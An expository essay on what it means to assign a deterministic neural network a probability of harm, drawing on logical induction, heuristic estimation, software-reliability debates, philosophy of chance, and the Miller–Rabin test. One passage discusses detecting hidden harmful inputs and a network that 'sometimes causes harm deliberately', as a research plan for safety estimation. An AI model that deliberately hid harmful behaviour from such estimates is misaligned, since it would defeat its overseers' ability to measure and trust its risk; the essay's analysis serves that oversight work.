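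Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) helps explain why the clerk isn't irrational. The usual defence of the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which holds that people who break them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. Suppose the clerk pays one cent for a bet that returns $1 if reply number 17 is harmful. If the reply is harmless, the bet loses in every logically possible situation. But a bookmaker could know this only by running the network, so the clerk loses for lack of information rather than through bad reasoning.

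Hacking saw that the argument supports only a weaker rule, that people's credences have to be consistent across the possibilities they themselves haven't ruled out. Until somebody runs the network, the clerk has ruled out neither answer, so the rule allows any credence between 0 and 1.

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman kept the ordinary rules of probability but applied them within a limited set of sentences and inferences. For example, the clerk might make sure that the credences for "reply 17 is harmful" and "reply 17 is harmless" add up to 1, without tracing everything that follows from the weights.

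Credences of one in two and one in a million both pass this test. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about approaches like Hacking's, which relax the axioms until someone proves the implication but don't determine what the probabilities should be before then.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose treating credences as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a credence of 50%. A slow process of deduction publishes more and more proved sentences as the days pass. The traders are programs that use each day's prices to determine what to buy and sell. Each program's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

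A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process publishes a proof, the trader makes a sure profit of 50 cents a day. The researchers call a market a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

They also prove that a computer program can produce one. The program gives every trader a limited budget and combines them into one trader, with less weight on those later in the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The gains over all days therefore total at most $1.

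This criterion implies that every price converges and that the limiting prices obey the ordinary axioms of probability. Prices can also become accurate long before any proof appears. For example, suppose each sentence in a series states that a more distant digit of π is a 7. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10% as n grows. By the same theorem, if one in a million outputs in an endless series of computations is harmful and no efficient method can identify which, the price on day n of the sentence "the nth output is harmful" approaches one in a million.

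This is probably the best formal account of why someone might give a fixed computation a probability of one in a million. But very little about one network follows from it, because the theorem concerns an endless series and doesn't establish how soon the prices become good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. For example, one could set every price to zero on day 23. A developer who consulted the market on the day of a release would therefore have no guarantee about that day's price.

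Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because no computable rule gives, for every provable sentence, a day by which its price will be close to 1. A single network output is easier because a finite calculation settles it, but anyone who has finished the calculation no longer needs the estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

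Their work also shows why a sensible credence can have a terrible track record. They describe a series of sentences in blocks, each block ten times as long as the one before. Every sentence in a block depends on the same unpredictable digit of π. A credence of 50% is reasonable for each sentence, yet a billion in a row may be true. The clerk's credences could have a similarly poor record if one unnoticed feature of the weights determined the replies to thousands of queries on the list.

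### The presumption of independence

A logical inductor's prices improve as more results come in. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask instead how someone can estimate a quantity from the structure of the problem, before seeing many similar cases. Their starting point is a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

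E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are a standard example. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² that both are true, which predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the same method predicts about one pair.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. By chance, there may be no pair between 10,000 and 10,100, or several, and the method allows for this. Someone might also notice a connection that changes the estimate. For example, the same reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1 as pairs that differ by 2, but only one pair differs by 1, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimate by about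 30%. The calculated probabilities don't include the risk that someone will discover another connection.

Their example of SHA-256, a widely used function for scrambling data, is closer to a neural network because its full definition is public. They ask whether any 256-bit input produces an output of 256 zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 2^-256 chance of producing all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 2^-256)^(2^256), or about 63%. The mathematician would know whether such an input exists, but 63% is a reasonable credence for everyone else.

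Assuming that a network's features are independent can make harm seem far less likely than it is. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action only when it is "too large" in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature is responsible for each direction, and each is active on one input in 100, assuming independence gives a harm rate of 10^-40. But if a common cause activates all 20 features together, the rate is one in 100.

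Proving a limit on the harm rate would be safer. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this is unrealistic for large networks, because a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between the network's parts. The alternative is to assume the parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate.

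Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure for doing this, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess at the quantity's value. They list six properties it should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument shouldn't change the estimate. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

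They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. Proving that A = 1 raises the best guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. A correct but partial analysis of a network's weights can mislead in the same way, especially if the person presenting it chose which parts to analyse.

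### A reasonable estimate that cannot be the true rate

The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example, which it credits to Eric Neyman, of the kind of estimate the clerk needs. Someone picks a function with N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it is harmless on all of them and a 50% chance that it is harmful on exactly one. Anyone can read the function's definition, but working out which kind it is would take an infeasible amount of computation.

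If all inputs are equally likely to arrive, the true harm rate is either 0 or 1/N. The reasonable estimate is the average of the two:

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N)

For a function with 20 input bits, N is 1,048,576. The estimate is 0.48 in a million, and the true rate is either 0 or 0.95 in a million. (A computer could easily check a function this small, so the numbers are only for illustration.)

The estimate is certain to differ from the true rate, but it is the best single number to use. It is the fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the next random input proves harmful. It also has the smallest expected squared error, 1/(4N²), compared with 1/(2N²) for reporting either 0 or 1/N.

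If someone has tested k different inputs and found no harm, each untested input has a probability of 1/(2N − k) of being harmful. This probability rises with k because there are fewer inputs left that could be the harmful one. After half the inputs have passed, it has risen from 1/(2N) to 2/(3N), while the probability that a harmful input exists has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and the estimated harm rate from 1/(2N) to 1/(3N).

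The Alignment Research Center uses the example to show that an estimation method has to be able to give weight to logically impossible cases, which the standard axioms forbid. Suppose a method outputs only rates that are exact for some actual distribution of inputs. It can output a rate above zero only if that distribution includes a harmful input, and finding one is infeasible, so it will generally output 0. To output 1/(2N), it has to give weight to both possibilities, one of which is logically impossible.

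### What "equally likely" means for a trained network

In Neyman's example, the 50% comes from how someone picks the function. If they picked thousands of functions this way, about half would be harmless, and the average harm rate would be close to 1/(2N). Developers don't pick a trained network this way. Training usually starts from random weights but then changes them to produce particular behaviour. Nobody knows what share of the networks training could have produced have a hidden harmful input.

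The 50% is hard to justify on the grounds that there seems to be no reason to favour either possibility, because that reasoning gives different answers depending on which possibilities one counts.

| Possibilities treated as equally likely | Estimated harm rate | With 20 input bits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless everywhere; harmful on exactly one input | 1/(2N) | 0.48 in a million |
| Harmless everywhere; harmful only on input 1; harmful only on input 2; and so on | 1/(N + 1) | 0.95 in a million |
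| Every way of labelling the N inputs harmful or harmless | 1/2 | 500,000 in a million |

The last row makes learning impossible, although it may look the most neutral. Even if half a million inputs had passed a test, the probability of harm on the next untested input would still be 1/2, because every input's label is independent of the others. Any sensible estimate therefore needs some assumption about how a network's behaviour on one input relates to its behaviour on others, and that assumption can't be derived from ignorance.

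The Alignment Research Center gives another example of how much the selection process matters. In it, a network causes harm whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and an input has to satisfy all of them. A random input satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time. For 100 clauses, the presumption of independence gives a harm rate of (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This is exactly the average rate if someone decides by coin toss whether to put "not" in front of each variable.

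But if the formula's author put "a" in every clause, without a "not", every input in which a is true would satisfy the whole formula, so the harm rate would be at least one half. A reader could spot this pattern at a glance, but its equivalent in a large network might be very hard to see. The Alignment Research Center therefore says that treating a trained network as a randomly sampled one would give a terrible estimate.

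It proposes starting from that estimate anyway, then trying to correct it using all the information that went into training. It argues that since training selected the weights, an equally efficient process should be able to record why it selected them. If a network sometimes causes harm deliberately, that record should reveal it. This is a research plan, and the argument doesn't show that anyone can extract the information in a usable form.

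The centre's work on "surprise accounting" offers a way to judge when to stop looking for hidden structure. One example is a circuit with eight input bits that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads, or 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits, including one bit for the explanation itself. Then noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half explains the result completely and reduces the total to 23 bits.

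The circuit's designer had made the bottom half by copying and negating the top half, so there was probably nothing more to find. In general, the centre proposes comparing the remaining surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a language model, selection happens throughout training, and the centre expects that researchers would have to build the explanation as training proceeds.

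A developer could also look at earlier networks. If investigators had found hidden failures in three of ten similar models, 30% would be a better starting point than 50%. That would turn part of the logical question into an empirical one. But the count would miss any failures nobody had found, and the next model might differ from the earlier ones in relevant ways.

For a trained network, then, the 50% is a credence that needs its own evidence. The assumption of exactly one harmful input also needs evidence, and may matter more. A 1% credence that the network responds harmfully to one input in 1,000 would add ten in a million to the estimate, about 20 times the original figure for 20 input bits.

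### Code uncertainty and unknown weights

Statisticians who work with slow simulation programs have long faced the clerk's problem. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan list the sources of uncertainty in using such a program to predict the real world. One is "code uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what the program would output for inputs nobody has run it on. The output is knowable in principle, but each run may take hours. They distinguish this from "parametric variability", which arises when some input conditions vary in use and the user leaves them unspecified.

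For a fixed network, code uncertainty corresponds to not knowing the output h(x) for a given input x. Parametric variability corresponds to not knowing which x will arrive. To represent code uncertainty, Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the program as an unknown function and model it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each run of the program narrows the range of likely outputs, especially for inputs similar to the one used in that run.

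This works well when similar inputs give similar outputs, as they often do in physical simulations. It is much less promising for rare harm in language models. For example, Angell and colleagues' estimates for Phi-4 differed by a factor of 300 million between two wordings of the same request. A harmless reply to one wording may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will reply to another.

Machine learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about which weights, or which general rule, the training data support, rather than uncertainty about what known weights will do. If a developer trains five networks on the same photographs of mushrooms and the networks disagree about whether a new mushroom is poisonous, that suggests the photographs don't settle the question, and more labelled photographs might help.

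The clerk's problem starts after the developer has chosen one of the five networks and fixed its weights. The clerk could learn what that network will output for a given picture by running it once, but not by gathering more photographs. The run would not show whether the mushroom is actually poisonous. By the usual measure, there is no uncertainty about the weights of a single network when they are known, yet the clerk may have no idea what the network will do.

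Someone who can only send queries to a company's model hasn't seen its weights, so they are also uncertain about an empirical fact that the company could reveal by publishing a file. With the file, they would still be uncertain, like the clerk, about what those weights do.

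## Whether a deterministic network can have a chance of harm

The clerk can't tell which replies will be harmful, but the weights, the queries and the seeds already determine the answer. It is tempting to conclude that a network has no chance of harm at all, and that "one in a million" only measures somebody's ignorance. The argument goes like this:

1. A deterministic system gives each input either a harmful output or a harmless one.
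2. A neural network with fixed weights is a deterministic system.
3. Therefore no chance strictly between 0 and 1 belongs to the network.

The statement about deterministic systems is true by definition, once a detector defines which responses are harmful. The statement about networks is true of the function M(x, s), which takes a query and a seed, but less clearly true of a running service. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) lists conditions a program must meet to guarantee the same result from the same inputs. For example, the hardware must have no intermittent faults, no memory may survive from earlier runs, and the program can't read a clock. Few chatbot services meet all of these conditions. But one can usually count whatever else affects the result as a further input, so the flaw in the argument lies elsewhere.

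The argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because a fixed result for every pair of query and seed rules out a chance between 0 and 1 only once the query and seed have arrived. Suppose a device uses radioactive decay to choose the 20 bits for the small network with one harmful input. If anything in nature happens by chance, the next output has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being harmful, even though the network is deterministic. That chance depends on both the network and the device, so a different device could give the same network a different chance.

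Ladkin and colleagues make a similar argument about dice. If a robot hand throws a die in a closed room, anyone who records its speed, spin and height at release can calculate which face will come up. Odds of 1/6 appear only when the throws vary over some range and the people betting can't record those values. They compare treating the result as a property of the die to treating a road accident as a propensity of the cars.

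So the network alone has no chance of harm strictly between 0 and 1. But the network together with whatever supplies its queries and seeds might have such a chance, depending on how it supplies them.

### The dispute over software reliability

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall discussions from about 30 years earlier in which some software experts said that programs fail "systematically". Unlike a metal part, which wears out, a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. The experts concluded that it was meaningless to give a program a probability of failure.

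Bishop and colleagues, including the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They reply that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make the program fail or when those inputs will arrive. They call this uncertainty "aleatory", meaning it is in the world and not just in people's beliefs about it.

This reply combines two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about which inputs will arrive is about the world, and one can reduce it by observation. But the code already determines which inputs cause failure, so not knowing them is logical uncertainty. The mathematician of the previous section would know every failing input and still not know when one will arrive, so the reply works for the mathematician but not for the clerk. Suppose engineers plan to replay 5,000 recorded demands through a reactor's shutdown program and have the full list. They might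 reasonably give a credence of 1/1,000 that the program will fail on demand number 17. But they already have every input, so none of the uncertainty behind that figure is aleatory.

The standard definition of failure probability doesn't need the logical part. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define a function that is 1 if the program's output for an input is correct and 0 if it isn't. The "probability of failure on demand" is the probability that an input drawn from the stated distribution gives a 0. This is the harm rate r(D) for a network without sampling, with "incorrect" in place of "harmful". Finding all the failing inputs would not change this number until somebody repaired the program. The two uncertainties probably seem like one because engineers usually repair the faults they know about, so the remaining failures tend to come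 from inputs that nobody has identified.

Littlewood put this more clearly in an email discussion in March 2015, reusing words first written 30 years earlier. He argued that the main uncertainty lies in the software's "interaction with the world outside", and above all in when an input that causes a failure will arrive. The engineer Nick Tudor (2015) replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that an unpredictable world does not make the software's execution random, and that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't.

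Tudor is right that the execution isn't random. But Littlewood had also asked how else anyone would answer the question "How reliable?", and "it works or it doesn't" doesn't answer it for a program that works on nearly all inputs. Tudor preferred to let developers show that software is acceptably safe without a failure rate, which may be sensible engineering policy but doesn't make the rate meaningless. In the same discussion, Papadopoulos (2015) compared the problem to throwing dice. Physics gives the result if enough is known about the throw, but people still find probability the best way to reason about it.

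Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* uses an urn to show how a deterministic program can have a chance of failure. After each run of the program, someone puts a ball in the urn. The ball is numbered for the input and is white if the output was correct and black if it wasn't. Because the program is deterministic, a ball's colour depends only on its input. Drawing a ball from the mixed urn is still an ordinary game of chance, in which the probability of black equals the share of past runs that failed.

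But the urn contains only past inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future input distribution must be identical to the past one, not just similar. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular input switches it into maintenance mode. If the old records don't contain that input, a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures that don't appear in those records.

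### Counters and leap years

The later criticism is better than the argument from determinism. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object mainly to the assumption that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs. The usual formulas for testing software depend on treating the runs as a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with a constant probability of success.

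One of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that adds 1 to a stored counter on each run. It works 65,535 times in a row, then is certain to give a wrong output when the counter returns to zero. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also point out that defects cluster. In one library of numerical programs, about 80% of the components had no known defect, so an engineer who finds one defect in a component should expect more there. Errors are also more common at the limits of a permitted range.

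Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the rules for using the model. One first has to define a trial, including the state the program starts in. If the counter goes back to zero before each run, the problem disappears. And if the program fails on a certain date, the date is one of its inputs, so four years of records without a 29 February are little evidence of how it will behave on one.

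This is logically correct but of limited use in practice, because people often don't know all the inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Standards bodies have also disagreed about using statistics to assess software. Daniels and Tudor note that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical methods for software, while DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, doesn't let safety assessors use software failure rates as they use hardware ones.

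Daniels and Tudor allow that the constant-probability assumption may hold for a simple program with no stored state. A language model's network is closer in this respect to such a program than to most software, because it keeps nothing between requests. The service resends the earlier conversation as part of the input. The date in a chatbot's standing instructions is also part of the input, but an agent that keeps notes in files does have stored state.

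If harmful replies cluster around one topic, r(D) doesn't change, and independent queries from D still produce harmful replies at a constant rate. But a tester who finds one harmful reply should become more suspicious of similar queries. A single constant probability can't represent this change in the tester's credence about a fixed function.

### Chance in a deterministic world

The radioactive device gave the 20-bit network a chance of harm by adding physical randomness. Users don't choose their questions with such a device. If the whole world is deterministic, including the users, then this morning's state of the world fixes which query will arrive at noon. Some philosophers think that chance doesn't exist in such a world.

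Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in such a world the only chances are 0 and 1. The main argument uses a rule from the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, which connects chance to credence. If a reasonable person knows that the chance of an event is x, and everything else the person knows bears on the event only through its chance, the person's credence in the event should be x:

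C(event | its chance is x, and E) = x

E stands for the person's other evidence. Lewis calls evidence that meets the condition "admissible". For example, reports of a coin's past tosses are admissible because they affect your credence in heads only through what you learn about the coin. A film of the next toss is inadmissible because it shows how the coin lands.

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out Schaffer's reasoning before rejecting it. Suppose that in a deterministic world, a harmful reply at noon has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. The world's history up to this morning and the laws of nature together entail either that the reply will occur or that it won't. Anyone reasonable who knew both the history and the laws would therefore have a credence of 1 or 0 that it will occur. Lewis held that past history and the laws are admissible, so this credence must equal the chance.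 The chance is therefore 1 or 0, which contradicts the assumption.

Glynn answers that chances are relative to a level of description. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants, each with one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so by Mendel's laws the chance that an offspring has round, green peas is 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.1875. If physics is deterministic, the chance of the same event given the exact positions of all the particles is 0 or 1. Glynn accepts both figures. An event's chance can differ between Monday and Thursday without contradiction, and Glynn thinks it can also differ between genetics and particle physics. If so, the particle positions are inadmissible relative to the genetic chance, and Schaffer's argument fails. In *Emergent chance*, List and Pivato (2015) defend a similar view with a formal model and argue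 that such higher-level chances reflect more than ignorance of the details.

If Schaffer is right and the world is deterministic, every figure of one in a million about a network is a frequency or a credence. If Glynn is right, some of these figures may be chances, but a harm rate can be a chance only if something makes it stable. Glynn's argument depends on Mendel's laws being real laws. They fit Mendel's experiments with 29,000 plants, and they also imply what would have happened in crosses that nobody made. By contrast, "One in a million of this product's queries gets a harmful reply" might stop being true when a tax deadline approaches.

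### The roulette wheel

The method of arbitrary functions, as philosophers call it, is a well-known explanation of such stability in roulette. Strevens traces it through Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. Suppose a wheel has equal red and black sections, and the speed of the spin alone determines where it stops. As the speed increases, the result alternates between red and black in narrow bands. In any small range of speeds that covers a good number of bands, about half of the speeds give red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy, and he calls the constant share, here one half, the strike ratio.

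A person spinning the wheel can't hit a particular narrow band of speeds on purpose, so the speeds vary smoothly across many bands. Suppose the speeds run from 10 to 20, with 15 the most common and their frequency falling linearly on both sides, and the colour changes every 0.01. Neighbouring red and black bands are then almost equally likely, and the probability of red lies between 0.499 and 0.501. A croupier with a different favourite speed would get red with nearly the same probability. "Arbitrary" refers to this freedom in the distribution of speeds.

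The freedom has limits, since a machine that could set the speed to within 0.001 could get red every time. Strevens therefore says that the physics of the wheel almost but not quite determines the probability. He proposes that the probability of red equals the strike ratio if the speeds in nearly all long series of actual spins have a smooth enough spread. This spread doesn't itself have to be a chance distribution, so the account allows probabilities in a deterministic world without assuming more basic ones.

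Rare outcomes can have chances too. If red covers a millionth of the wheel's edge, each extra turn still brings red past the pointer once, so the speeds that produce red lie in narrow bands throughout the range. A croupier whose spins vary by many turns would get red about once in a million spins.

### Whether harmful inputs are mixed finely and evenly

For a network, the input takes the place of the speed. The network with 20 input bits and one harmful input fails the test because that input is the only red band, so how often harm occurs depends entirely on how often D produces it.

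Other networks of the same size pass. Suppose a network gives a harmful output whenever its input has an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit switches the result, so harmful and harmless inputs are thoroughly mixed. If fair coin tosses set the bits, the harm rate is exactly 1/2. If each bit independently has a 30% chance of being a 1, the rate differs from 1/2 by less than a hundred-millionth, and when that chance is 10%, the rate is still 49.4%. Some distributions give very different rates. For example, if every bit appears twice, the number of 1s is always even and the rate is 0.

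One could even build a network that passes with a harm rate of about one in a million. It would compute the scrambling function SHA-256 on its input and misbehave only if the first 20 bits of the result were all zero. In almost any large and varied set of queries, whether about tax, cooking or the weather, about one in 1,048,576 would make it misbehave, so its harm rate would be nearly independent of D.

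Trained language models almost certainly don't work like this. Harmful and harmless inputs can lie close together, since rewording a request can change its harm probability enormously, but the method also needs them to be mixed evenly. Rosenthal, who proposes a definition of probability along these lines, requires the share of starting conditions that lead to the outcome to be about the same in every region that isn't too small. Rewordings of a request for a poison recipe would therefore have to produce harm about as often as rewordings of a request for a soup recipe. Developers train models to treat the two differently, and people who try to provoke harm get it more often than people who don't.

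It's also unclear what a "region" of texts would be. Speeds have a natural order, but two questions can be spelled almost alike and mean very different things. Strevens notes that microconstancy depends on how one measures the starting conditions. Somebody who knew all the harmful inputs could therefore make the mixing look perfect by listing one after every 999,999 harmless ones. The list would be useless, because there's no reason to expect real traffic to be spread smoothly along it.

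A network might still pass within a narrow area. If harmful replies to questions about income tax depended only on small accidents of wording, spread evenly across all such questions, a tax question could have a fairly stable chance of harm. This would need checking, for instance by measuring the rate of harmful replies separately for students, pensioners and small businesses. Across all queries, though, r(D) depends as much on D as on the network.

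### Why seeds are different

Choosing tokens at random is much more like spinning a roulette wheel. For a fixed query, the seed plays the role of the wheel's speed. The generator that turns the seed into noise is deterministic, but it is designed so that neighbouring seeds give unrelated results. Ladkin and colleagues note that predicting a good generator's output without running it takes more computing power than anyone has.

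Suppose a service uses 32-bit seeds, about 4.3 billion in all, and a query has h(x) = 1/1,000,000. About 4,300 of the seeds then give a harmful reply, and they should be scattered over the whole range with no visible pattern. The rate of harmful replies to this query therefore barely depends on how the service picks its seeds. It would be about the same if the service took its seeds from the clock as if it used only even numbers.

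The seeds in use must be numerous and varied. If a developer sets the seed to 42 for every request, this query always gets the same reply. If the service rotates through 1,000 seeds, there is about a 0.1% probability that at least one of them gives a harmful reply. The share of harmful replies to this query is then either 0 or at least one in 1,000, so it can't be one in a million.

So when a service uses many seeds, h(x) is plausibly a chance, at least if we accept that chances can exist in a deterministic world. The harm rate r(D) averages h(x) over the queries that arrive, so r(D) is plausibly a chance only if the mix of queries is stable too.

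### Queries, conversations and users

Someone who doubts that there are such chances can still define the probability of harm as a frequency. In the simplest account, it is the share of harmful replies among all the replies the model ever gives. This has odd results for rare events. If a model is retired after 400,000 replies, the probability was 0 if none was harmful and one in 400,000 if one was, so it could not have been one in a million, whatever the model was like.

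Actual counts also don't separate accidents from regularities. Strevens imagines an urn in which half the balls are red, but 90% of the 10,000 draws ever made from it happen to be red. Another 500 draws would most likely have been about half red, yet on the simple account the probability of red was 90%. Strevens also imagines a country where 20 of the 200 presidents in its history are called James. Nobody would conclude that further elections would have produced 10% Jameses.

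One can instead use a hypothetical frequency, the share there would be if the draws went on indefinitely. For a network this is r(D), as long as the queries keep coming from the same D. The speaker has to say what would stay the same, because "if this model answered queries forever" leaves open whether the users, the prices and the news would change.

Both kinds of frequency need a reference class, the class of cases over which one counts. Ladkin gives the example of a healthy 60-year-old man about to take two steps forward. His chance of dying while doing so depends on where he is standing. On the unprotected edge of a 50-storey building, death is nearly certain. At a tram stop, the chance depends on how often trams come, and on his own lawn it is the small risk of a sudden heart attack or something similar. He belongs to many classes at once, and "healthy men of 60" is too broad to be much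 use.

A chatbot's rate of harm depends on whether we count replies, conversations or users. Suppose a million users each send 1,000 queries, in conversations of ten queries, and 1,000 of the billion replies are harmful. The harmful replies might go to 1,000 different users, or they might all go to ten users, each of whom gets only harmful replies in ten conversations.

| Counted over | One harmful reply each for 1,000 users | 100 harmful replies each for ten users |
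|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conversations with any harmful reply | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Users with any harmful reply | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A narrower class changes the figure again. In the earlier tax example, tax questions have a rate of one in 10,000 and cooking questions have a rate of 0. One could keep narrowing the class to tax questions from self-employed people, then to those sent in April, and eventually to one exact query with one exact seed. That last class has a rate of 0 or 1, so the argument from determinism applies again. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class for which there are enough data. This is reasonable, but the choice of class then depends on what data somebody happens to have, so the advice is a rule for choosing credences and not a way of finding the one true frequency.

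### A known rate and a query in hand

Suppose an operator knows that r(D) is exactly one in a million. Before the next query arrives, the operator's credence in a harmful reply should also be one in a million. This follows from the Principal Principle if r(D) is a chance, and from common sense if it is a frequency. Once the query arrives, the operator can read it and has the weights and the seed, but hasn't run the network. Should the operator's credence still be one in a million?

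Taken strictly, the Principal Principle doesn't help here. The query, the seed and the weights together entail the reply, so they bear on the outcome directly and not through its chance, which makes them inadmissible in Lewis's terms. Lewis's rule is also about a reasoner whose credences obey the probability axioms, and given these facts such a reasoner would assign the outcome a credence of 0 or 1. Even if, using Glynn's levels, there is a real chance of one in a million at the level of "a query from this traffic", the query's exact text is still inadmissible because it is lower-level information, like the positions of the particles in the pea plant.

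A sensible weaker rule for a person who can't do the calculation is to keep the known rate until something about the query gives a reason to change it. If the query is about tax and the rate for tax questions is one in 10,000, the credence should rise to one in 10,000. If the query also mentions a sister's birthday and nobody has any idea whether that matters, the credence should stay at one in 10,000. Logical induction leads to similar credences in the long run when no efficient method can pick out the harmful cases.

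The rule also gives the clerk a figure for the whole list. If the clerk learns that r(D) is one in a million and that the list is a million independent draws from D, the clerk should put the probability of at least one harmful reply at 63%. The mathematician reached the same figure because the queries were unknown, whereas the clerk has the queries but hasn't done the calculation. The clerk may notice that one query appears 10,000 times on the list. If the service doesn't sample its replies, those 10,000 replies are either all harmful or all harmless.

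How someone got the query also matters. If a colleague forwards it with the message "look at this one", it is no longer a random draw from D, so the rate for D is weak evidence about it.

### A prime number test

All these probabilities are in everyday use in the Miller–Rabin test, where the arithmetic is exact. Encryption software often needs very large prime numbers, which it finds by testing random odd numbers. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It picks a random number a, called the base, and finds the remainder when a^d is divided by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. If not, the program squares the remainder and divides by n again to get a new remainder, repeating this up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 appears, n passes. Otherwise, n is certainly composite (not prime).

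A prime passes with every base, but a composite number can also pass with some bases. For example, 91 = 7 × 13 is composite, and 91 − 1 = 2 × 45. Dividing 2^45 by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, so 91 fails with base 2. Dividing 10^45 by 91 leaves a remainder of 90, so 91 passes with base 10. In all, 91 passes with a fifth of the bases from 1 to 90 (18 of 90). No odd composite number above 9 passes with more than a quarter of its bases, so the probability that one passes with ten independently chosen bases is at most 1 in 4^10 = 1,048,576.

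This one-in-a-million figure is a frequency over runs with different bases, and it holds for every large composite number. The number n corresponds to the query, and the bases correspond to the seed. If a good generator picks the bases, the figure is also as good a candidate for a chance as h(x) was.

It is not the probability that a number which has passed ten rounds is composite. Whether a particular number is prime is a matter of arithmetic, with no chance in it, so any figure other than 0 or 1 has to be a credence. It also depends on how common primes are. Among odd numbers with 1,024 bits, about 1 in 355 is prime. Out of 355 million random ones, about a million are prime, and all of these pass. The other 354 million are composite, and the bound allows up to 338 of them to pass:

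354,000,000 / 4^10 ≈ 338

Up to 338 of the roughly 1,000,338 numbers that pass could therefore be composite. The bound allows the credence that a number which passed is composite to be as high as 3.4 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 3,000. Someone who took the test's "one in a million" as the probability that such a number is composite would be claiming a risk about 350 times lower than the bound supports.

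The starting figure of 1 in 355 comes from a theorem about how primes become rarer as numbers grow. No theorem gives a similar figure for the share of trained networks that have a hidden harmful input, which is why the 50% in Neyman's example was so hard to justify.

For random numbers, the true risk is far smaller than 1 in 3,000, because most large composite numbers pass with only a tiny fraction of their bases. In 1993, Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance proved a bound that averages over all odd numbers of a given length. By this bound, the probability that a random 1,024-bit number is composite, given that it passed a single round, is below one in a trillion. The bound does not apply to a number supplied by a stranger. In that case, we know only that a composite number passes at most one in 4^10 runs, and the credence that the number is composite depends on how far one trusts the stranger.

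## What is lost when both uncertainties go into one figure

A developer who doesn't know the harm rate r(D) can still give a single probability that the next query will end in harm. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the rate is one in 10 million, gives 9% to one in a million, and gives 1% to one in 10,000, in case the network has a fault that nobody has found. To get the probability for the next query, the developer multiplies each rate by its credence and adds the results:

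0.90 × 0.0000001 + 0.09 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00000118

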